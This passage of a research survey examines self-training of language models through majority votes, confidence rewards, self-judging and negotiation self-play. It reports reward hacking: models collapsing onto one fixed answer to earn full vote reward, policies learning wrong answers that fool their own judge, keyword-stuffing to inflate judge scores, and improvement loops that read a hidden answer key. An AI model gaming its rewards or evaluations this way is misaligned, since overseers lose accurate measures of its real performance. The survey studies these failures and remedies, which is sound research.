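The first three benchmarks test competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science. Zuo and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on benchmarks other than the one it had trained on. In a run by Wilson and colleagues, held-out problems with a wrong majority answer switched to a right one about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. Neither result could occur if training on a question changed only the answers to that question.

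### How wrong votes can give useful gradients

A training step sums the gradients from many questions and applies the result to shared parameters. To measure how much wrong votes distort this sum, Wilson and colleagues stored the gradient of every response's log-probability. They could then compute the updates that votes and correct labels would each produce from the same responses.

Two correct-label updates differ when they come from different questions, so their similarity serves as a benchmark. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two correct-label updates from separate halves of the questions had a cosine similarity of 0.606, while a majority-vote update and a correct-label update had a similarity of 0.600. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.438 and 0.399. After a correction for sampling noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on all five models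 tested.

Their explanation is that the correct part of each gradient points partly in a common direction, whereas the errors point in unrelated ones. Over $B$ questions, the common part grows in proportion to $B$ and the errors only as $\sqrt{B}$. If votes are wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and each error is as large as a typical correct gradient, their formula gives the size of the total error relative to the correct update as

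$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(B-1)\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the average alignment between the correct gradients of two questions. They measured values of up to about 0.02 in the starting model. With $\rho = 0.02$ and 40% of votes wrong, the error is 59% as large as the correct update for a batch of 8 questions, but 26% as large for a batch of 256.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them, because the gradients from the other questions outweighed the wrong label. In a test with another model, randomly flipping 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction of the update. Flipping the same share, but always for the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, destroyed that direction. Errors that favour the same kind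 of response across questions therefore do much more harm than independent errors.

The comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, since correct labels then give no gradient. This removed 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. When every response is wrong, the majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer, and the measured agreement doesn't include the effect of that reward. The agreement also applies only to single updates. Over a full run, training on correct labels led to higher majority accuracy on held-out problems than training on majority votes.

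Repeated training may explain why these results seem to conflict with the early race, in which each question's own votes can decide its answer. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same questions until the answers locked in. The effect of a question's votes on its own answer can be negligible in one large batch but accumulate over many visits to that question, and Wilson and colleagues expect their result to fail in that case.

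### Collapse onto one answer for every question

Shared parameters can also lead to a much worse outcome than we would expect from analyzing one question in isolation. Majority voting gives the maximum reward when all responses to a question agree, so a model can earn it every time by giving the same fixed answer to every question.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed such a collapse with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 responses in each vote, and tested it on separate competition problems. When they trained it on MATH or past AIME problems, its best accuracy roughly matched that of training on correct labels. When they trained it on the third and more difficult set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final accuracy with correct labels, then fell sharply.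 Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse.

As accuracy fell on DAPO, the self-assigned reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply. The responses turned into nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. The KL penalty, with strength $\beta = 0.001$, did little to prevent this. At that strength and with a fixed reference, the idealised update can multiply the odds of an answer by up to $e^{1000}$.

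A similar run shows that the reasoning can remain partly correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, came to give the same answer to every problem. They print two responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already named this way of exploiting the vote in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*.

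If most responses to a question give 68.4 grams, a majority vote on that question alone would never select 0. The collapse therefore depends on shared parameters, as do the gains above the ceiling. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of labelled problems to decide when. This adds an outside check to a method that is attractive because it needs no labels.

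Other remedies change the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to correct popular wrong answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewarding only the most common answer discards useful information about the others. Of these methods, only tool verification can provide evidence from outside the model that a unanimous answer is wrong.

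### Confidence and entropy rewards

Some methods reward confidence directly, without comparing final answers. An entropy reward is higher when the model's outputs are less varied. Since entropy is minus the average log-probability, minimising it has the same aim as rewarding high log-probability.

Self-certainty, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the model's choice of each token with a uniform choice from the whole vocabulary. For a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the reward is

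$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big),$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution and $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. This reward has no upper limit. Suppose the most probable token already has a probability of 99%. Dividing the probability of every other token by ten raises it only to 99.9%, but adds about 2.3 to the reward, because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. A model can therefore keep earning more without changing any of its likely answers.

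Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B maintained its performance on mathematics with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. The results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a reward for confidence favours a similar kind of response on every question, so its errors add up. They found that the update from the confidence reward matched the update from correct labels less well than the update from majority voting did.

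Zhang and colleagues use confidence in a more limited way. They divide each written solution into steps and measure, after each step, the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. A solution scores well if its final answer is the most probable one from an early step onwards. Trained with this reward and an exploration bonus, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% when trained on correct labels. However, the reward still depends on the model's probabilities, so a solution with a wrong final answer also scores well if the model rated that answer most probable from early on.

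### Confidence and knowledge under self-training

Accuracy scores don't show whether a model has become too sure of its answers. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied overconfidence in a simpler loop with no vote or other reward. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions and then trained on its own answers, right or wrong. They tested every version of the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

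| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and the overall ranking of answers barely changed, but confidence rose. The starting model was already far too confident, at 96% on average, so Sumit and colleagues first rescaled its scores to match its accuracy. After the same rescaling, the final model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The most confident answers also became less reliable.

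Training on one's own answers need not cause this. For exact samples from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Sumit and colleagues traced the rise to two departures from this ideal. They trained on each answer twice, and their sampling method cut off the least probable tokens. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds under this procedure, but stayed flat in the only run that trained on each answer once and sampled from all tokens.

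A majority-vote reward has no such neutral case, because selecting the most common answer pushes the policy toward it even with exact sampling. Its effect on confidence can also be harder to repair. Sumit and colleagues removed most of the overconfidence without labels by rescaling each new model so that its average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. Rescaling can't change which answers rank highest. In the example with two questions, complete lock-in makes the model fully certain of one right answer and one wrong answer, and rescaling can't reduce its confidence in only the wrong one.

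### Results by model, task and starting accuracy

The most favourable results come from mathematics problems on which the model already does fairly well. Yang, Xia and colleagues (*From the Inside Out*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks, once with majority votes as the reward and once with correct labels. The last row gives the share of the correct-label gain that voting achieved, calculated from their scores.

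| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| After training on votes | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| After training on correct labels | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| Share of the gain from voting | 26% | 39% | 67% |

Training on the test labels lets a model memorise answers, so the third row overstates what it could do on new problems. Even so, voting did worst where the starting accuracy was lowest, as expected from the case of an isolated question. On AIME 2024, agreement among responses rose much faster when training on votes than on correct labels, and accuracy levelled off at about step 125, soon after agreement peaked. Penalising low diversity and weighting votes by confidence raised the average over the three benchmarks only from 51.6% to 53.3%.

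The results for GPQA-Diamond support the same conclusion. The benchmark's questions have four options, and the two Qwen2.5-Math models started close to the 25% expected from guessing. One gained 1.2 points and the other lost 1.4, although both improved greatly in mathematics.

The choice of model also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Zuo and colleagues found gains for most models they tried, including several from the Llama family. Rahman and colleagues found that only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved with majority voting, while others failed or collapsed. Zuo and colleagues tested each model on the questions it had trained on and used 64 responses per vote, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested on separate questions and used 16. Rahman and colleagues also spread their training questions over all levels of difficulty, including many that the model answered correctly less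 than half the time. Any of these differences could explain their weaker results.

A model's training before the loop seems to matter more than its family. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, after which majority voting produced clear gains. When the worked reasoning was replaced with final solutions alone, majority voting didn't produce these gains, even after training on the same mathematical text.

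Another of their experiments separates the effect of wrong labels from the effect of votes that change with the model. They replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept these labels fixed. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Fixed wrong labels may be less harmful than changing votes because a model can't earn its reward by answering 0 to every question. Alternatively, these models may need little information from the reward. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones did. Gains on Qwen models are therefore weak evidence that the votes taught the model which answers were right. A control run with random rewards on the same questions would help settle this.

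## How the judge's preferences drift and are exploited

When a model's average score for its own responses rises from one round to the next, the responses may have changed, the judge's standards may have changed, or both. Determining whether the responses are better requires an outside check, such as an answer key or new human ratings.

### Measuring the three changes

Researchers can separate these changes if they save the model after every round. Let $S_{jk}$ be the average score that the judge from round $j$ gives to the responses from round $k$. An ordinary training log contains only $S_{tt}$, the score that each model gives its own responses. Its increase has two parts:

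$$S_{t+1,t+1} - S_{t,t} = \big(S_{t,t+1} - S_{t,t}\big) + \big(S_{t+1,t+1} - S_{t,t+1}\big).$$

In the first bracket, the old judge scores both the old and new responses. In the second, both judges score the new responses, so the difference measures preference drift. Suppose the old judge gives the old responses 3.0 and the new ones 3.4, while the new judge gives the new ones 4.1. The model's self-assigned score rises by 1.1 points: 0.4 from the change in responses and 0.7 from a more lenient judge.

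The remaining quantity is the gap between $S_{tt}$ and the score an outside check gives the same responses. Training can widen this gap without any change in the judge, by finding responses that the judge overrates. Drift in the judge's preferences does not necessarily widen the gap. In the original self-reward experiment, the judge's agreement with people rose by three points over two rounds.

Average scores can also hide drift. Preference training uses only the order of the responses, so adding half a point to every score does no harm, but reordering the responses may do a lot of harm even if the average stays the same. Comparing how successive judges rank the same responses detects this reordering.

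The outside check must also be inaccessible to the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes automated improvement loops that found and read the answer key. Their reported scores were 100% on all six test suites, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%.

### Self-preference

A model that prefers its own writing seems a poor judge for its own training. This preference is hard to measure because a good model's responses may deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated bias from quality by comparing each judge with a reference. Pairs of models answered 500 AlpacaEval prompts, and each model compared the two answers in both orders. Three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) supplied the reference verdicts. A judge's bias score is the win rate it gives its own responses minus the win rate the reference gives them.

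Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own responses when comparing them with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the reference verdicts gave them 54.5%. Without the reference verdicts, Qwen would have appeared to favor itself, because Llama judged the win rate to be 50.0%.

The bias scores were large for some small models and close to zero for most large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points before instruction training and 0.2 afterwards. Rewriting all responses in one style reduced the bias, which suggests part of the bias is a preference for a familiar style. In one test, the rewriting lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

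The largest bias scores could come from poor judging rather than self-preference. A judge that picks winners at random gives itself a win rate of 50%, so if its responses deserve to win only 8% of the time, its bias score is 42 points. Random errors pull every win rate toward 50%, so clearer evidence of self-preference comes from models that win more than half the time and still overrate themselves. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 62.8%, while the reference gave it 60.2%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0%, while the reference gave it 92.4%. These differences are too small to distinguish easily from zero, because the reference verdicts matched human choices on only 74 of 100 prompts.

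Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found much larger effects, but for names instead of responses. They asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of competing models. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its choices when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, 53% when the prompt gave it no identity, and 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. The preference followed the assigned name, so it should matter little in a training loop whose judging prompt doesn't identify who wrote the response.

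Neither study tracked the bias through rounds of self-reward training, so neither shows whether it grows there. Chen and colleagues write a judge's score for response $y$ as $Q(y) + b(y)$, where $Q$ is the true quality and $b$ the bias. In the basic self-reward loop, the same model writes both responses in a pair. If its bias is the same for everything it writes, $b$ cancels, and the pair's order depends only on quality. On this account, self-preference distorts training in this loop only if it favours some of the model's own responses over others, for instance the most typical ones. It could also distort loops that compare the current model's responses with those of an earlier version.

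### Training the judge as well

The basic loop trains the model only to respond, and any change in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes responses, grades them out of five, and acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own written judgments of the same response.

In each round, the model writes 7 responses per prompt and 11 judgments of each response. For each prompt, the meta-judge takes the response with the most varied scores and compares the judgments of it in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these comparisons into a rating for each judgment, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest-rated one. The model trains on preferences between responses in all four rounds, but on preferences between judgments only in the first two.

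The researchers also had to control response length. For each training pair, the method chooses the shortest response among those scoring near the top and rejects the longest among those near the bottom, rather than simply using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With this rule, the average length rose only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters, but it reached 2,212 when they turned the rule off in the last round. The meta-judge preferred longer judgments too, so they discarded pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

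The table compares the method with self-reward training under the same length control. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and agreement is measured against human rankings on 190 held-out prompts.

| | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, judge trained | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Win rate, judge not trained | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
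| Agreement with people, judge trained | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Agreement with people, judge not trained | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

The win rate rose in every round, but agreement with people peaked in the second round and had returned to its starting level by the end. On responses from the starting model, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 more often than the untrained judge in most comparisons. But by the fourth round, the two agreed with GPT-4 about equally often (64.5% and 64.4%) on pairs that each judge had selected itself.

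The judge became more lenient. Its average score for responses from the unchanged starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The meta-judge appears to be the cause. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices teaches the judge to give higher scores whatever the response contains. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment it read first. When the scores were equal, it chose the first judgment 48% of the time at the start and 88% a round later.

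The leniency is harmful because the scale ends at five, so scores can't all rise equally. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that scores approached the maximum and became less useful for telling responses apart. The judge partly made up for this by awarding scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions allowed only whole points. Adding a meta-judge didn't give the loop a fixed standard, because the meta-judge was the same model and drifted as well.

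### Discounting unstable rankings

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses preference drift as a warning sign. If two successive versions of a model rank the same responses differently, the ranking is probably unreliable and the next version should learn less from it. Because the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the paper grade poorly when prompted to, the reward is the model's own log-ratio, $\log \pi_t(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$.

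The current and the previous model each rank the same five responses to a prompt. Kendall's correlation $\tau$ is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Averaging over prompts gives the consistency rate $C = (1+\tau)/2$, the share of pairs on which the two versions agree. The training loss then mixes each preference pair with its reverse:

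$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

If $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(u) = C$, or $u = \log\big(C/(1-C)\big)$. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, whereas CREAM's is lowest at a $u$ of about 2.2 when the two versions agree on 90% of pairs, about 0.4 when they agree on 60%, and zero when they agree on half. The algorithm applies the same average $C$ to all pairs in a round, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as concentrating on consistent pairs. It therefore slows learning when the judge is unstable overall, but doesn't single out the doubtful comparisons.

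The table shows average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. In the fixed-weight rows, the researchers tuned $C$ by hand instead of measuring it.

| Model and method | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, plain self-reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3, fixed weight | 80.2 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-2, plain self-reward | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
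| Llama-2, fixed weight | 49.4 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |

CREAM prevented the collapse in accuracy on Llama-2, but the fixed weight did too, so most of that benefit came from training less strongly on every pair. Better labels helped Llama-2 far more than using bad labels more cautiously. An external reward model, helped by the benchmarks' own labels, raised its accuracy to 59.4.

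The rankings were very unstable under plain self-reward. Successive Llama-3 models agreed on both the best and the worst of the five responses for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, while random rankings would agree on 5%. With CREAM, the models agreed on 19% and 59%. Wang and colleagues also report average Kendall correlations of −0.22 and −0.08 for plain self-reward, but no set of rankings of five untied responses can produce both these and the Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.50 that they report for the same rankings. The exact size of the instability is therefore uncertain.

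However, consistent rankings can still be wrong. In the idealised loop that raises every probability to a power, successive models would rank the responses identically, so $C$ would equal one and CREAM would not stop the loop from converging on a wrong answer.

### A hidden answer key

From inside the training loop, one can see that a judge is unstable but not that it is consistently wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, therefore compared a self-judge's verdicts with an answer key that neither the judge nor the training used. The task was GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and the main model was Qwen3-4B. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning and had it return only a final answer and a short explanation. This kept accuracy near 20%, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

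In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The gap between the two figures depends on two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $m$ the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge accepts a share $1-m$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

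$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m.$$

Before training, Qwen3-4B's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The formula gives a gap of $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$. More than two thirds of the final gap of 0.735 therefore existed before training, and self-play added the rest.

Since $f$ can't exceed one and $m$ can't be negative, the gap is at most $1-a$. This bound holds for every judge at any given moment, so it can't be falsified, though Zhou says it can. In the experiments, Zhou predicts the ceiling from the accuracy before training and measures how close the gap comes to it. The prediction works only if training doesn't lower accuracy much.

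| Setting | Accuracy before | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

The gap was small where accuracy was high, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge was slightly too strict. With reasoning on, there were few wrong answers, but the judge still accepted more than half of them, so a small gap does not prove that the judge is good.

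### What moved, and why

Zhou tested whether training had changed the responses or the judge's standards by having the pre-training judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the 4B model's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. For the 8B model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The judge was the same both times, so the responses had changed. Length bias can't explain the increase, because the wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

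*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a cruder form of exploitation, in which an optimiser rewriting a prompt in a loop found that the judge gave weight to certain keywords. The optimiser then made every explanation open with a standard passage full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning.

A control experiment shows that the judge's reward caused the inflation. Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm, but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, and the gap moved by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate in this comparison rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat.

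Selection without any training had a similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou took the one the model's own judgment favoured. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59, but raised the share of programs that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%.

### Transfer to other judges

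If the model had only learned its own judge's quirks, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou had other models grade the same wrong answers. The last two columns show how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, which is zero for a judge that can't tell them apart.

| Judge | Accepts before | Accepts after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
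| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Zhou attributes the weakness of unanimous verdicts to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of unconvincing ones. If half of the wrong answers are convincing, each judge accepts 50% of them. Two independent judges would both accept 25%, but these two both accept 41% because they tend to be fooled by the same answers. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, they both accept 81%. Changing the voting rule would not avoid this as long as an extra vote for acceptance can only help an answer, because all the votes move in the same direction.

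Shared errors were only part of the problem. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, but three independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would still have unanimously accepted 47%. When the unanimous verdict was used as the training reward, the three judges agreed on wrong answers even more often, accepting 73% unanimously, up from 41%. The 14B model, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% instead of 56%.

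### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain helped little, as the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the candidate. Hiding the candidate gave about the same rate.

If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge accepts a wrong candidate only when it has produced the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of them as a judge, which puts the limit at about 7%. A rate of 71.9% is far above that, so the instruction to recompute can't have produced independent solutions.

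With the judge's blind solution as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds and three runs. This fix prevented the false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. Two short rounds may be too few to tell whether it can improve accuracy.

The conditions also favoured the remedy. Zhou had restricted the policy so that it answered 20% of questions correctly, while the same model could solve 93% as a judge. A judge that can't solve the task gains nothing from committing to an answer first. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased the 1.7B judge's from 0.59 to 0.64. If the judge and policy make the same mistakes, the judge's committed answer can confirm a wrong one, as a majority vote can. The remedy also requires a final answer that a program can compare.

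### How far the result extends

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of that year. The main result also depends on switching off reasoning. When Zhou reran the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy in three of five runs, and didn't rise in the other two. The ordinary judge in the Gemma test could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and could reason, so some of the blind solver's advantage there may come from the extra computation.

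Evidence from related set-ups is mixed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), training on a judge's reward raised the judge's acceptance rate in all 11 configurations where it was recorded, but average accuracy on held-out questions rose by no more than 4 points in any of 12 configurations. Training on correct labels instead raised one policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward had limited accuracy in that case. For another policy, even correct labels had no clear effect, so the training recipe may explain the flat accuracy. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers were fooled less severely.

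Training against a judge model doesn't always produce answers that the judge overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on rewards from a judge adjusted so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers were right. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout. The unadjusted judge in the comparison also undervalued the answers, by 9 to 13 points.

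### Tastes and values

No answer key exists for whether a reply is kind, fair or well written, so the gap formula can't use accuracy here. The nearest substitute is the judge's agreement with people, but there is little evidence on it. With a trained judge, agreement rose and then fell back. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the decline to a growing difference between the model's responses and the older, human-written ones in the test. If so, the test could miss changes in how the judge grades the model's current responses.

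A small set of human labels can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that researchers tuned a judge's prompt until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesize that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The meta-judge's growing preference for high scores fits this hypothesis, but it is a change in leniency, not in what the judge values. None of the experiments above measured whether self-training changes how a judge weighs candour against tact, or caution against helpfulness.

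Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric before reading the response. That might stop a persuasive response from changing the standard, but the same model would write the rubric, so any drift in its preferences would affect the rubric too.

A direct test of whether the judge's preferences had drifted would have every saved version of the judge compare the same pairs of responses. The responses in each pair would differ mainly in one quality, such as how bluntly they make the same criticism. People would also have to rate fresh responses from each round, because a change in the judge could be an improvement and the fixed pairs might not include the kinds of response the model had learned to produce.

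## Self-play between negotiators, task-setters and solvers

In a game with fixed rules, the scoring can't drift as a judge's standards might. What the players learn then depends on how much their interests conflict and whether one of them also chooses the tasks.

### Negotiation under three objectives

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied the conflict and kept the rest of the game the same. Two players exchange messages about how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows only what the items are worth to itself, and neither can score more than 10 points. Each then privately submits a list of the items it claims. If the two lists add up exactly to the items on the table, the players score their shares. Otherwise both get nothing. When a player's own share is worth $X$ to it and the other's share is worth $Y$ to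 the other, its reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y.$$

The game is cooperative for $\lambda = 1$, mixed for $\lambda = 0$, and zero-sum for $\lambda = -1$.

In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds and also tested the models with paid human players. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

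| | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 |
| Score with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Agreement with a copy of itself | 6.8% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Agreement with people | 32.7% → 64.0% | 13.3% → 76.5% |

The cooperative result is more surprising, because two copies playing a common-interest game can settle on a convention that no outsider shares, yet most of the gain carried over to people. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the model to overfit to itself. However, the cooperative score with people had begun to decline before the tenth round.

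The model mostly learned to complete the game rather than to bargain. In mixed games with people, scores rose with the number of training rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but there was almost no correlation (−0.04) among games that ended in agreement. Inconsistent messages, such as offers of items that didn't exist, fell from 27% to 6%. Even after training, only 49% of mixed games with people ended in a division that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Self-play also added little when the model could already play the game. After fine-tuning on cooperative dialogues written by GPT-4, the model scored 11.0 with people, and self-play raised its score only to 11.7 before the score fell to 10.5 in the third round.

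Training failed under the zero-sum objective. The model didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary trials with people about 95% of games ended without agreement. It had learned to submit the opponent's share instead of its own. Two copies that both make this mistake still submit compatible lists, so self-play never corrected it. With a partner who follows the rules, both lists name the same items and the deal fails. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of games with positive scores, which left the model to learn from a few odd successes.

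The zero-sum rules also leave little to learn. A player who claims every item can't lose, because either the opponent has claimed nothing or the lists clash and both score zero. Since both players can guarantee themselves at least zero this way, neither can guarantee more, and both claiming everything is an equilibrium whatever they have said. A policy can therefore be optimal in this game even if it never reaches a deal and is useless as a negotiator.

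### What transfers from zero-sum games

SPIRAL (2025) trained language models by self-play on other multi-turn zero-sum games and tested whether this improved their reasoning outside the games. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for SPIRAL and for Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two methods in which the model sets its own tasks. All three methods start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training.

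| | Before | SPIRAL | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven mathematics benchmarks | 42.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| MATH | 68.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 37.4 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 51.5 |

Training on games raised most of the scores, especially on MMLU-Pro, but lowered the score on olympiad problems. Such different training produced similar gains, so it is doubtful that each game taught a different skill. A base model can improve a lot just by learning to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly, which any of the three methods could teach.

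### When the task is a move

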